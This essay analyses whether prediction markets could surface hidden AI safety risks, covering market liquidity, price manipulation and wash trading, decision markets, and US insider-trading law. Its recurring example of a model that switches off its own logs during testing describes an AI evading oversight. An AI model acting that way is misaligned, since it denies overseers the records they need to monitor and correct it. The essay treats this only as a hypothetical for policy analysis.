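Variance here measures how uncertain a trader still is about the value. If ac = 0.1, the variance is about 22% higher for people who rely on the price than for people who did the research. If the research costs five times as much, it is 2.7 times as high. Like Kyle's formula, this one applies only loosely to a contract that pays a dollar or nothing, but the direction is the same. The more the research costs, the less completely prices reflect what it finds.

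Testing a model might cost a security firm $100,000, which it couldn't expect to earn back from the research-pause contract. Traders seem to have exchanged only about 27,000 of these one-dollar contracts in 14 months. A firm with more money to trade would also reach the contract's "position accountability level" of $25,000. On US exchanges, traders can usually exceed such a level, but they may have to explain the position.

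An engineer who sees a failed test at work doesn't have to search for the information, but risks dismissal by trading on it. If the engineer thinks a trade carries a 1% chance of losing a job worth $1 million, the trade has to earn $10,000 to break even. The four accounts that bet on GPT-5.2 made about $13,000 in total, or little more than $3,000 each. After OpenAI fired an employee, everyone else there presumably raised their estimate of the risk.

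### Tying up 97 cents to earn three

Suppose an incident contract has 18 months to run and trades at 3 cents. Someone who thinks the incident won't happen can sell it, but an exchange normally makes the seller put up enough to pay the full dollar. The seller ties up 97 cents of their own to earn 3, a return of 3.1% over 18 months, or about 2% a year, and could lose the whole 97 cents. If a government bond pays 4% a year, it is a better investment.

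Buyers tie up money too, but much less of it. Write p for the contract's price, π for the chance that a trader gives the event, r for the yearly interest rate on safe bonds and T for the number of years to run. A trader who wants to do at least as well as the bond will

- buy only if p is below π / (1 + r)^T
- sell only if p is above 1 − (1 − π) / (1 + r)^T

With an annual interest rate of r = 4% and T = 1.5 years until the contract settles, a trader who believes the chance is 3% buys below 2.8 cents, sells above 8.5 cents, and has no reason to trade in between. Even someone certain that the event won't happen wouldn't sell below 5.7 cents, so a contract on an impossible event could stay at 5 cents for months.

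This hides the kind of change a warning should reveal. Suppose public information justifies a 3% chance, but the price has drifted up to 8 cents because nobody finds it worth selling. An engineer then learns something that raises the chance to 8%. The engineer would buy only below 7.5 cents, so no trade happens and the price stays the same, even though the chance has almost tripled.

Traders can get out early by selling, but in a thin market they may get a bad price. A shorter contract helps more. On a one-month contract, the trader who puts the probability at 3% would buy just below 3 cents and sell above 3.3 cents. But a flaw in a new model might take a year to cause an accident, and with a series of monthly contracts the engineer would have to place a new bet every month.

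Locked capital can't explain the state of the research-pause contract, however. In June 2026 a seller could have tied up 90 cents to earn 10 cents by the end of the year, an annual return of about 20%. That should have tempted anyone who was confident there would be no pause. Perhaps few people were confident, or perhaps the rules weren't worth studying when people traded only $4 a day in that market.

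If the exchange pays the bond rate on everything that traders deposit, both limits become p = π, and small probabilities would be much more informative. The exchange can fund the interest by investing the deposits in bonds, although traders would still bear its fees and the risk that it fails. Interest keeps a patient seller from losing out, but it doesn't give an outsider a reason to sell to someone who may have seen the test results.

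### Paying for the market

Empiricrafting's essay *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* proposes that AI developers, large technology companies and philanthropists subsidize markets on AI's effects. A sponsor could put its own money on both sides of a contract, as a company does when it runs an internal market using Hanson's formula, or pay other people to post offers to buy and sell. Polymarket already allows this kind of sponsorship. According to the essay, nobody knows how large the subsidies would have to be.

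A subsidy gets around Milgrom and Stokey's theorem because it gives outsiders a reason to trade even if they expect to lose to better-informed people. But if the sponsor pays people simply for posting offers, they can collect the money while nothing is happening and withdraw their offers at the first suspicious purchase. The engineer would then find plenty of sellers on quiet days and almost none after buying the first few hundred contracts. A sponsor that trades with its own money can promise to keep trading, but it will lose more the more the engineer knows.

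Most of the contracts that Empiricrafting proposes would not reveal a hidden safety concern, however much money was traded on them. They cover employment and wages in particular occupations, which the US government publishes, or AI models' scores on capability tests. Forecasts of these could help a student choose a career, but an engineer's knowledge of one failed safety test would hardly help traders predict them.

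Empiricrafting also sets out four tests for a workable contract: people can check the result, the data will keep appearing in the same form, no trader can easily change the outcome, and enough people care. A contract on one developer's safety incidents would have trouble meeting the first three. The essay warns against data that depend on "a single company's voluntary disclosure". SB 53 requires disclosure to the state, but a company could still illegally withhold a report, and the public wouldn't see the reports anyway.

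An outside test would be a better basis for settling a contract than a company's report. A foundation could sponsor a contract that pays if a named evaluator publishes evidence, within 60 days of a model's release, that the model switches off its logs. The result would be public and dated, and the developer couldn't prevent it by staying silent. An engineer who had seen the failure could buy before the release, which might give customers three weeks' warning. But once someone has thought of the question, the evaluator might as well run the test immediately. The market would be worth funding mainly where testing was expensive or the developer refused access before the release, because the evaluator could then use prices to decide which of many possible faults to look for first.

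Developers have the money to sponsor these markets, and Empiricrafting names them among the natural sponsors. They would gain a good deal from forecasts of which jobs AI will replace. They have a less obvious reason to pay strangers to bet on whether their own models are dangerous, so a foundation or a government would probably have to fund those contracts.

A sponsor could also run a forecasting tournament instead of a market. In a comment on the essay, a Metaculus employee described the company's tournament on AI and jobs, which offers $30,000 for accurate forecasts and $5,000 for good comments. Forecasters in a tournament don't need anyone to take the other side, and they tie up no money. The comment prizes also reward them for explaining their reasons, which a market price doesn't show. An engineer could enter under a false name, though collecting a prize might require a real one. The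 organisers would still have to determine afterwards who was right, and if the developer never disclosed the incident, they would score the engineer's forecast as wrong.

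## Manipulation, and what happens when decisions depend on the price

If customers or officials judge a model by the price of a safety contract, its developer has a reason to change that price. The developer could make an accident look unlikely by buying contracts that pay if nothing goes wrong. Staff who trade might also change the outcome they have bet on. Even an honest warning causes a problem, because the developer may heed it and prevent the accident, and the trader who bet on the accident then loses money.

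### Why a manipulator can improve a price

Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that someone who tries to distort a price can make it more accurate. They add to Kyle's model a trader who wants the price near some target and will lose money to get it there. The other traders know about the manipulator but are unsure of the target.

If everyone expects a developer to buy about 30,000 reassuring contracts, the market maker allows for them and the price doesn't move. Only the difference between the actual and expected purchases has any effect. That difference carries no information about the danger, so it acts like noise trading, which is the source of informed traders' profits.

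Kyle's formulas extend to N insiders who all know the truth. Each expects to earn

su / [(N + 1)√N]

and together they remove N/(N + 1) of the variance in the public's estimate. Take a contract at 20 cents, so that s is 40 cents, with ordinary noise of u = 10,000 contracts. A single informed trader would expect to earn $2,000. If learning the truth costs $4,000, nobody does so and the price reveals nothing.

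Now add a manipulator whose purchases vary unpredictably, with a standard deviation of 50,000 contracts. Total noise rises to about 51,000 contracts. Two informed traders can now expect about $4,800 each, while a third would bring everyone's profit below $4,000. So two people learn the truth, and their trades remove two-thirds of the variance, at the manipulator's expense. (The bell-curve assumption makes these figures rough, as before.)

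In his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson says the effect holds "if most anyone can play". An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), also assumes that traders don't mind risk. Neither assumption suits a public contract on a danger that a dozen engineers know about. The exchange bans those engineers from trading, and most people wouldn't want to risk their careers. Extra profit might attract outside analysts, but they would be guessing about a test they hadn't seen. The argument works better for an internal market, where the company lets informed staff trade and gives them the money to do it.

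Laboratory experiments on manipulation have had mixed results. Hanson, Oprea and the economist David Porter (2006) gave some traders a reason to push the price up. Prices stayed about as accurate as before, because the other traders allowed for the bias when deciding which offers to accept. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues asked outsiders to forecast an asset's value from market prices alone. Traders with a stake in those forecasts tried to distort the prices, but apparently didn't make the forecasts worse. However, in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that well-funded manipulators whose only aim was to mislead observers could do so. A developer worth a trillion dollars would be more like these manipulators.

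Fear of manipulation can also do damage. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), people acting as managers made too little use of market prices when they suspected manipulation, and chose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating the market. An executive who disliked a market's warning might therefore be able to discredit it just by suggesting that a rival had manipulated the price.

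### How long a false price lasts

Outside the laboratory, the evidence comes mostly from bets on elections. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) examines apparent attacks on a 2004 betting exchange and charges of manipulation in New York's old election markets, and also reports a new experiment. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) traces every trade in a large 2012 market. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports the biggest experiment, which nudged prices at random on the play-money site Manifold.

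| Market | What moved the price | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|
| TradeSports, September 2004 | Large sales cut George W. Bush's price by 13 points in 14 minutes | About 45 minutes after the sales ended |
| TradeSports, October 2004 | One trader cut Bush's price by 44 points in three minutes | A few minutes |
| New York election bets, 1880–1944 | 19 alleged manipulations | Usually a few days |
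| Iowa Electronic Markets, 2000 | 11 planned trades by a researcher | Usually a few hours |
| Intrade, election day 2012 | One trader blocked a rise in Barack Obama's price | Several hours, until the trader withdrew |
| Manifold, 2023–24 | Random nudges of 5 points | More than half remained after 60 days |

The Manifold experiment covered 817 markets. Rasooly and Rozzi pushed the price up in about a third of them and down in another third, and left the rest alone. Just after the trades, average prices in the first two groups were 10 points further apart than they would otherwise have been. The gap was about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Each trade cost no more than 200 units of play money, which users could then convert into a $2 donation to charity.

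Real money seems to help markets resist manipulation a little. When Manifold introduced markets in a currency that people could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi moved the prices in 110 of these markets by 4 points each. The resulting gap closed faster than it had with play money, but it was still visible after six days. The average trade they used to move a price cost $15.72, and the most expensive cost $175.

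Presidential markets probably recover faster because they have many traders, who can compare the price with polls. On Manifold, prices also recovered more in markets with more traders, by 33% in the first week compared with 17% in those with fewer. They recovered by 47% where the forecasting site Metaculus had a similar question and by 23% where it didn't, although chance could explain this second difference.

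Rasooly and Rozzi's model suggests why an outside forecast matters. Traders push a price back when they have their own reasons to think it is wrong. If they adopt the price as their own estimate, they leave it where the manipulator put it. Outsiders betting on a secret test result have almost nothing but the price to go on. If someone moved a safety contract from 12% to 7%, it might therefore stay at 7% for months, whereas a fall to 1% would look odd enough for people to question.

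### Seven million dollars on Mitt Romney

Even in a busy market, one determined buyer can supply a large share of the money on one side. People had wagered more than $230 million on Intrade's 2012 election contracts, yet one account supplied about a third of the money placed on Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate, in the last two weeks. The account lost about $6.9 million betting on him.

On election day the trader offered so many Obama contracts on Intrade at about 70 cents on the dollar that nobody could push the price higher, while Obama's price kept rising on Betfair, a rival exchange. The trader spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes that evening to hold Intrade's price still. Others could see that the contracts were a bargain, but buying them all would have taken over $100,000, and they couldn't get new money to the exchange in time. When the trader stopped at about 9 p.m., Intrade's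 price jumped to Betfair's level.

Rothschild and Sethi can't be sure of the trader's motive. The trader may have thought Romney would win, but could have made the same bet more cheaply at Betfair. They find political manipulation more plausible, because making the race look close might keep donors giving and voters turning out.

A false price can be useful to a manipulator even if it lasts only minutes. One of the 2004 attacks cost about $20,000 and won wide press coverage, at a time when a full-page advertisement in The Wall Street Journal cost $200,000. But a developer would usually want the price to stay low, which wouldn't attract coverage, so it would have to keep the price down for as long as regulators or customers were watching.

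### Fake volume

People trust a price more when many others seem to have traded at it. A manipulator can fake that activity too by wash trading, which means trading with oneself or an accomplice so that nobody's position really changes. US law prohibits wash trading.

Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, looked for wash trading in every Polymarket trade from November 2022 to October 2025. They first scored each wallet by how consistently it closed its positions. Honest traders do this too, so the researchers then adjusted each wallet's score towards the scores of the wallets it traded with, repeating this until the scores settled. A wallet ends up with a high score if it consistently closes its positions and trades almost entirely with others that do the same.

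By this measure, nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume looked like wash trading, and 14% of its 1.26 million wallets appeared to engage in it. The suspected share of volume peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in October. Suspected wash trading made up 45% of all volume in sports markets and 17% in election markets. In one case, 200 wallets with names beginning "MAY" traded over 116 million contracts, almost all with each other, and lost a total of $57.86.

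These are estimates, because nobody has a list of proven wash trades to check them against. Most of the wallets were probably not trying to influence forecasts. Polymarket charged no fees and didn't check identities, and users hoped it would reward heavy traders with a new cryptocurrency.

But the same trick could help a developer. It could push an incident contract down to 5 cents with real trades, then have two of its own wallets trade back and forth at that price. An official who saw millions of dollars in volume might conclude that many people thought the model was safe. Polymarket also ranks markets on its home page by their volume over the previous day, so the fake trades would lead more people to see the false price. The amount of money needed to move the price today is a better sign of depth than volume. Offers to trade can also be fake, but anyone can test them by accepting them.

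### What a calm price would cost

Suppose a sponsor runs an incident contract using Hanson's formula, with b at $100,000. Informed engineers think the chance of an incident is 20%, and the developer wants the price to show 5% until the release in three weeks. Pushing it from 20% to 5% costs

100,000 × ln(0.20/0.05) ≈ $139,000

If the engineers are right, the developer gets back about $125,000 of this on average, so the expected loss is only $14,000.

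The engineers can buy the price back up the next day, and the developer can push it down again. If this happens every day for three weeks, the developer can expect to lose about $294,000 and has to put up $2.9 million. The engineers have to put up only about $361,000, but they are likely to run out of money or lose their nerve first.

If a new model added 5% to OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion, a three-week delay would cost the company about $144 million in sales. Spending $294,000 on manipulation would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of an on-time release by even a quarter of a percentage point. The sponsor would have to set b at about $49 million, and accept a possible loss of about $147 million, to make the expected cost of manipulation match the sales at stake. The public contracts on AI safety are so thinly traded that holding down the price of one would cost far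 less than in this example.

The cost of manipulating the market is therefore a weak deterrent. Fear of exposure may be a stronger one, since a developer caught trading to make its own model seem safer would look worse than one with a volatile price. It could try to hide the trades by using anonymous wallets or a friendly investor, but an employee who knew could report that too.

Employees who own shares lose money if the price in an internal safety market alarms investors, so they have a reason to bet on reassuring outcomes even if nobody asks them to. Traders who know this can allow for it, as in Hanson and Oprea's model, but only roughly, because they don't know how many colleagues are betting honestly.

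### Traders who can change the outcome

Someone who bets on an election can rarely decide it, but an engineer who bets on a model may be able to make it fail. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, built a model of this problem. Employees trade a contract on some event, such as a project finishing on time, and each can also spend effort to make the event more or less likely. For employee i, the chance π of the event satisfies

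ln[π / (1 − π)] = i's prior view + everyone's evidence + (m₁ + m₂ + …)

where each m is one employee's effort to change the outcome. It is positive if the effort makes the event more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. The cost of effort rises ever more steeply, and is the same in both directions.

In this model, everyone who bets tries to make the event turn out the way they bet. Much of this effort is wasted because it cancels out, and the rest changes the outcome the market was supposed to forecast.

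One of their results is worrying for safety because it implies that a market can make an incident more likely. Suppose the price is below 50 cents and two traders dislike risk equally, but one thinks an incident is more likely than the price implies and the other thinks it is less likely. The first trader's estimate is closer to 50%, where a given effort changes the probability more. An effort of 0.5 raises a 20% chance to 29%, but a 2% chance only to 3.3%. The first trader therefore tries harder to cause the incident than the second does to prevent it.

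This depends on sabotage being no harder for an engineer than prevention. For most engineers it is surely harder, because it would trouble their conscience and could send them to prison. People who bet that no incident will happen have a good reason to make the model safer, but they also gain if the company hides whatever goes wrong.

If the true chance of an incident is 20%, an engineer holding 156,000 incident contracts would raise their expected winnings by about $125,000 by making the incident certain. Few would attack their own product for that. More realistically, the engineer might notice a second fault that they could fix in an afternoon and leave it alone.

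### Safeguards against sabotage

Ottaviani and Sørensen leave solutions to later work, but their model suggests some. A company could limit how much each person can win. An employee would lose money by causing an incident if their shares lost more value than their contracts paid out. If an incident would cut the share price by 12%, someone with $1 million of shares would lose $120,000, so a payout of up to that amount would give them no financial reason for sabotage.

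A limit at this level would still allow a warning. With b at $100,000, five engineers would each need to buy about 76,000 contracts to move the price from 5% to 70%, and those contracts would pay each of them $76,000. Large shareholdings discourage frontier developers' staff from causing a danger as well as from reporting one. But contractors and new recruits may own no shares, so the company would have to set much lower limits for them.

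The contract can also depend on something that traders can no longer change. The developer could deposit a copy of the model with an outside laboratory on the day trading opens, and the contract could pay if the laboratory finds that this copy switches off its logs. An engineer who trades after that can't make the copy any worse. An engineer could still plant a fault beforehand, but would have to know that a contract on it was coming.

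If an outside firm runs the market, it could open the trading records to investigators after an incident and withhold winnings until the investigation ends. This would deter a saboteur but also worry an honest engineer who wanted to stay anonymous. Banning everyone who can alter the model from trading would be simpler, but it would exclude most of the people who understand the model.

### A warning that works loses the bet

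Suppose the model that switches off its logs has a 70% chance of causing an incident if the company releases it as it is, and a 2% chance if the company repairs it first. An engineer buys 1,000 incident contracts at 20 cents. The price climbs, managers investigate, and they repair the model. The contracts are now worth 2 cents each, so the engineer has lost $180 because managers acted on a correct warning.

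The engineer could try to sell before the repair, but other traders can anticipate it too. If the company repairs the model whenever the price is above 30 cents, no price matches what the contract is worth once the company responds to it. At 70 cents the company will make the repair, so the contract is worth 2 cents, but at 2 cents it won't, so the contract is worth 70. Traders might settle at about 30 cents if they are unsure what the company will do at that price and put the probability of a repair at about 59%. The chief executive then sees a price of 30 cents, although the danger from an unrepaired model is 70%.

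Share prices have the same problem. The economists Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Simpson Prescott analysed it in their 2010 paper "Market-Based Corrective Actions", with company directors and bank supervisors in mind. A share price reflects both a problem and the expected response to it, so it can become less informative when people use it to decide how to respond.

A small example follows their reasoning. Grade a model's faults from 0 to 10. Each grade takes $2 off a share that would otherwise be worth $100. The board wants to repair faults of grade 6 or above, and a repair adds $8 to the value of the share. If traders know the grade and expect the board to act correctly, prices look like this:

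| Grade of fault | Value if nobody repairs it | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $96 | $96 |
| 3 | $94 | $94 |
| 5 | $90 | $90 |
| 6 | $88 | $96 |
| 7 | $86 | $94 |
| 9 | $82 | $90 |

At $96, the board can't tell whether the fault is trivial and should be ignored, or serious and traders expect the board to repair it. If the fault is serious and the board does nothing, a share is worth only $88, so the price was wrong. If the board orders a repair whenever the price is $96, it will also delay models with trivial faults.

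The board could also run its own test, accurate to within one grade. The test alone can't reliably separate grade 5 from grade 6, which is where the decision changes. But a price of $96 fits only grades 2 and 6, and the test can tell those apart, so the board can work out the exact grade from the two together. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott likewise found that a decision-maker's own information and the market's complement each other. A regulator that relied on prices instead of testing models would therefore learn less from the prices too.

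Managers who respond to prices also give manipulators a new way to make money. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe a model by Goldstein and Alexander Guembel in which short selling lowers a company's share price, managers respond by dropping a good investment, and the company actually becomes less valuable. A short seller could do this to a listed AI developer by causing a false alarm just before it releases a sound AI model.

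### Bets that depend on the decision

A conditional contract deals with part of this problem. For example, traders could bet on whether a model will cause an incident by 1 September if the company releases it unchanged on 1 March. If the company doesn't release the model unchanged, the exchange cancels every trade and returns the money. The engineer who bought at 20 cents gets 20 cents back, so a successful warning costs only the interest on the stake.

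Let R be the chance of an unchanged release, q the chance of an incident if there is one, and p the price. A buyer's expected profit on each contract is

R × (q − p)

This is zero when p = q, however likely the release is. The price can therefore settle at 70 cents even if traders expect the company to repair the model, and the chief executive can read the danger directly from the price.

A second contract could cover incidents if the company spends a month on repairs first. If the first contract trades at 70 cents and the second at 2 cents, the prices are a reason to make the repairs. A pair like this is called a decision market when someone uses the prices to choose between the options.

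If the company cancels the release, the refund protects the engineer from a loss but also removes any profit. The engineer therefore expects to earn less from warning the company when it is more likely to act on the price. With 1,000 contracts bought at 20 cents and a true risk of 70%, the expected profit is $500 if the release is certain. If everyone knows that the company will cancel the release once the price is high, and R falls to 5%, the expected profit is $25.

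The market could pay 20 times as much in the rare case that the release goes ahead, which would bring the expected profit back to $500. But the company would then have to release the model in a randomly chosen 5% of cases, despite the warning. This might be acceptable for a decision about the colour of a website. For a dangerous model, the company could instead randomise a limited trial with few users and no access to important systems, though an incident in such a trial might differ from one in the outside world.

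A simpler remedy is to pay for the warning separately. If the company checks the model because the price rose, and finds the fault, it can give a bonus to those who bought early. People would then have a reason to buy whenever they expected the company to find a fault, even a harmless one, so somebody would have to judge how serious each fault was.

Conditional contracts also make one kind of manipulation cheaper. A rival that wants to stop a release can buy the incident contract until its price reaches 70 cents. If the company cancels the release in response, the exchange refunds the rival in full. A developer that pushes the price down to get a release approved has no such protection, because the release makes its bets binding. Creating a false alarm therefore costs less than creating false reassurance. A fee on cancelled trades would narrow the difference, though the engineer would have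 to pay it too.

### When the safer choice looks more dangerous

A conditional price estimates how likely incidents are to follow a decision. That can differ greatly from the decision's effect on the risk of incidents, because companies make decisions for reasons that traders can't see.

Suppose half of a developer's models are sound, with a 2% chance of an incident, and half have a serious flaw, with a 70% chance. The developer learns which models are flawed from private tests. It releases every sound model on time, but only one flawed model in ten. It delays and repairs the others, which reduces their chance of an incident to 15%.

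Outsiders know these habits but not the test result for the next model. Of every 100 models, the developer releases 50 sound ones and 5 flawed ones on time, so the chance of an incident after an on-time release is

(50 × 2% + 5 × 70%) / 55 ≈ 8%

The other 45 models are all flawed, and their risk after repair is 15%. The contract for an on-time release therefore trades at 8 cents, and the contract for a delay trades at 15 cents.

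A delay cuts a flawed model's risk of an incident from 70% to 15%. The price is still higher for delayed models because a delay is a sign that the tests found a problem. A regulator who took these prices at face value would wrongly conclude that delays nearly double the risk. If the developer acted on the prices and released every model on time, incidents would follow 36% of releases.

The traders in this example have made no mistake, so more money or more trading wouldn't correct the prices. The prices would change if traders knew as much as the developer. If the test result were public, or if enough informed engineers traded, the on-time contract for a flawed model would rise to 70 cents while the delay contract stayed at 15. The developer could also commit to deciding by the prices alone. Traders could then see everything its choice depended on, but the developer would have to ignore its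 own tests.

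## Whether the people who know may legally trade

In the United States, most engineers who traded on what they knew about a flawed model would risk being sued or prosecuted. Congress has never defined insider trading in a statute. Judges derived the offence from the general ban on fraud in section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the SEC's Rule 10b-5, so a court has to find that the trader deceived somebody.

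### Disclose or abstain

An employee with material non-public information about their company (undisclosed information that a reasonable investor would consider important) must either make it public before trading the company's shares or not trade. Courts treat trading without disclosure as deception, even if the employee sells through a broker and tells the buyer nothing. Their reason is that employees owe a duty of trust to the company's shareholders, including anyone who becomes one by buying the employee's shares.

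An engineer who has seen a model switch off its logs in a test can hardly use disclosure to become free to trade, because the disclosure has to reach investors in general. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983) quotes the SEC's lawyer saying that an insider who went to the SEC first would still not be free to trade. Publishing the test result might satisfy Rule 10b-5, but it would probably breach the engineer's confidentiality agreement, and the share price would fall before the engineer could sell.

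Consultants, lawyers and accountants take on the same duty if a company gives them confidential information for its own purposes and expects them not to disclose it. A contractor who tests models is therefore probably an insider under securities law, although SB 53 doesn't protect contractors who report what they find. Section 10(b) also covers unlisted shares, so an OpenAI employee who sold stock privately while hiding a serious danger could be liable to the buyer.

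The duty restricts only trades. An employee may decide not to buy, or may keep selling under a plan set before learning of the danger, but neither choice warns outsiders.

### When a worry is material

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about merger talks, the Supreme Court said that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size. The failed test in the earlier example was worth about 1.2% of the share price. Courts set no minimum percentage. At Anthropic's offering price, 1.2% of the company is about $13 billion, which a jury might easily consider important.

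The Court dealt more directly with product safety in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx sold a cold remedy and had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and so were not material to investors. The justices unanimously rejected a general rule that such reports must be statistically significant to be material. The remedy brought in about 70% of Matrixx's sales, which suggests that an uncertain safety report is more likely to be material at Anthropic than at Alphabet, because Anthropic depends more on AI for its revenue.

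An engineer who trades on a safety concern also weakens their own defence that the concern was trivial. Since a 1968 case about Texas Gulf Sulphur, whose insiders bought shares after a promising drill sample, judges have treated insiders' own trades as evidence that the information mattered.

Employees therefore have little chance of giving a lawful early warning by trading. A danger that would move the share price enough for outsiders to notice is almost certainly material, so trading on it would be illegal. Employees may be free to trade on a danger that would barely affect the price, but the trade would earn almost nothing and alert nobody.

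### Two Equifax employees

Prosecutors charged two Equifax employees who traded before the credit bureau announced its 2017 data breach, though neither had received a full account of it. Jun Ying, the chief information officer of one of Equifax's US businesses, worked out from colleagues' messages that Equifax was the victim. He looked up how a breach had affected the share price of Experian, a competitor, then exercised his stock options and sold the shares for more than $950,000. He avoided a loss of about $117,000, and a judge sentenced him to four months in prison.

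Sudhakar Reddy Bonthu, a software manager, was building a website for people affected by a data breach. His superiors told him the work was for a client, but he guessed that the breach was at his own company. He spent about $2,200 on put options and made roughly $75,000. He received eight months of home confinement.

An engineer who pieces together a danger from odd requests and cancelled meetings is therefore no safer legally than one who read the test report. Prosecutors could also establish fairly precisely when the two men knew of the breach, because it had already happened and other staff were working on it. It would be harder to show when someone's general unease about a latent defect became specific knowledge, though test records and chat messages would help.

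### Trading in another company's shares

An OpenAI employee who bets against Microsoft has no duty to Microsoft's shareholders. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar situation in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client planned to buy the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. He had no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but the Court held that he had deceived his firm and its client by secretly using their information for his own profit, which lawyers call misappropriation.

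Under this theory, the fraud charge would have failed if O'Hagan had told his law firm and its client that he intended to trade, because he would not have deceived them. By that reasoning, an OpenAI engineer who learned of a failed safety test could tell the company they planned to trade on it, then buy put options on Microsoft without committing this kind of fraud. OpenAI could still fire the engineer and sue for breach of contract.

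*SEC v. Panuwat* extended misappropriation to trades in a company that the inside information was not about. In 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug maker Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy the company. Within minutes he bought options on Incyte, a similar drug maker that had no part in the deal. Incyte's shares rose when the deal became public, and he made about $107,000. A jury found him liable in April 2024, and the judge upheld the verdict that September. Freshfields' *Judge Upholds Jury Verdict in SEC's First "Shadow Trading" Case* (2024) describes the case as a novel kind.

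*Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty* (Baker and Erroll, 2024) reports that Panuwat was also fined three times his profits. If a trader also had to give up the profit, a fine of that size would make the trade lose money on average once the chance of getting caught exceeded 25%, even without counting the loss of a job.

The appeal depends largely on Medivation's trading policy. The policy barred staff from using confidential information to trade the shares of "another publicly traded company", then listed significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat says the list was complete and didn't cover Incyte. The law firm Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that at the hearing on 11 June, one judge called the SEC's reading a "stretch", while another thought the policy's drafters had known what they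 were doing. The judges had not ruled when Akin wrote six days later. If they uphold the verdict, the Ninth Circuit will be the first federal appeals court to accept the theory, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider "Shadow" Theory of Insider Trading*.

An OpenAI engineer would have a weaker defence than Panuwat. Microsoft is a major shareholder and partner of OpenAI, and Anthropic is a direct competitor, so a policy worded like Medivation's would cover both, even on Panuwat's reading. A narrower policy might not. The SEC could then argue that anyone entrusted with an employer's secret has a duty not to trade on it, whatever the policy says, but one of the appeal judges pressed the SEC on whether that general duty could override a written policy. A better argument for the engineer might be that the danger was too small to matter to Microsoft's shareholders, for whom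 OpenAI is only part of the investment.

### The analyst who told his clients

The law is more lenient toward an insider who passes on a secret to expose wrongdoing. In 1973 Raymond Dirks analysed insurance shares for a New York brokerage. On 6 March, Ronald Secrist, a former officer of the insurance and mutual-fund company Equity Funding, told him that fraud had vastly inflated the company's assets. Secrist wanted Dirks to verify the fraud and make it public. He said that regulators had ignored similar warnings from employees. The SEC had in fact received some as early as 1971.

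Dirks went to the company's headquarters in Los Angeles. Senior managers denied the fraud, but some employees confirmed it. He urged William Blundell, the Wall Street Journal's bureau chief there, to write the story. Blundell didn't believe that so large a fraud could have gone unnoticed, and he worried about libel. Dirks and his firm held no Equity Funding stock, but he openly discussed the allegations with clients, and five investment advisers sold more than $16 million of their shares.

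The share price fell from $26 to under $15 in two weeks, and the New York Stock Exchange halted trading on 27 March. California insurance officials seized the company's records and found evidence of the fraud. The company collapsed soon after the Journal published its story on 2 April. Courts later convicted 22 people of related crimes.

The SEC conceded that Dirks had helped to uncover the fraud, but censured him anyway for tipping off his clients. In its view, anyone who knowingly received inside information from an insider inherited the insider's duty to disclose it or abstain from trading. The Supreme Court rejected this by six votes to three. Its reasoning runs as follows:

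1. Merely having secret information doesn't create a duty. The duty comes from a relationship of trust, and Dirks had none with Equity Funding's shareholders.
2. Someone who receives a tip takes on the insider's duty only if the insider broke that duty by giving the tip, and the recipient knew or should have known it.
3. The insider breaks the duty by tipping only if they benefit personally. Money counts, and so does a reputation that will bring in future earnings, or the chance to make a gift to a friend who trades.
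4. Secrist and the employees gained nothing and wanted to expose the fraud. They broke no duty, so Dirks had none to inherit.

Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, pointed out that Secrist had planned for Dirks's clients to sell their shares, hoping that the sharp fall in price would force the authorities to act. Blackmun thought Secrist had done through Dirks what he could not lawfully have done himself. The people who bought from Dirks's clients suffered the same loss whether or not Secrist profited.

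Equity Funding is probably the closest real case to what proponents of market warnings propose. An insider's knowledge lowered the fraudulent company's share price, and the fall helped stop trading in its shares. But Secrist had also gone to New York's insurance regulators on the day he spoke to Dirks. They passed his story on, and Illinois investigators found $22 million missing in a surprise audit of a subsidiary. His report might have exposed the fraud within weeks even if nobody had sold a share.

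### What an AI engineer could safely copy

Under *Dirks*, an engineer who gave an analyst evidence that a model was dangerous, purely to expose the danger, would not commit securities fraud, and the analyst's clients could then sell their shares. The test depends on what the engineer gains, so it seems to apply even if the developer has broken no law. Staff who own shares in their employer would lose money from such a leak, which should help them show that they didn't act for personal gain.

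The engineer still couldn't sell, and couldn't tip off a relative. In *Salman v. United States* (2016), a banker had given secrets to his brother, who passed them to Bassam Salman, who traded on them. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld Salman's conviction, holding that a person benefits personally by giving information to a relative who trades on it, even if he receives nothing in return. An engineer who tipped off a short seller for a share of the profits would clearly have received a personal benefit, and one who later accepted a job at the fund might have trouble showing that the job wasn't a reward for the tip.

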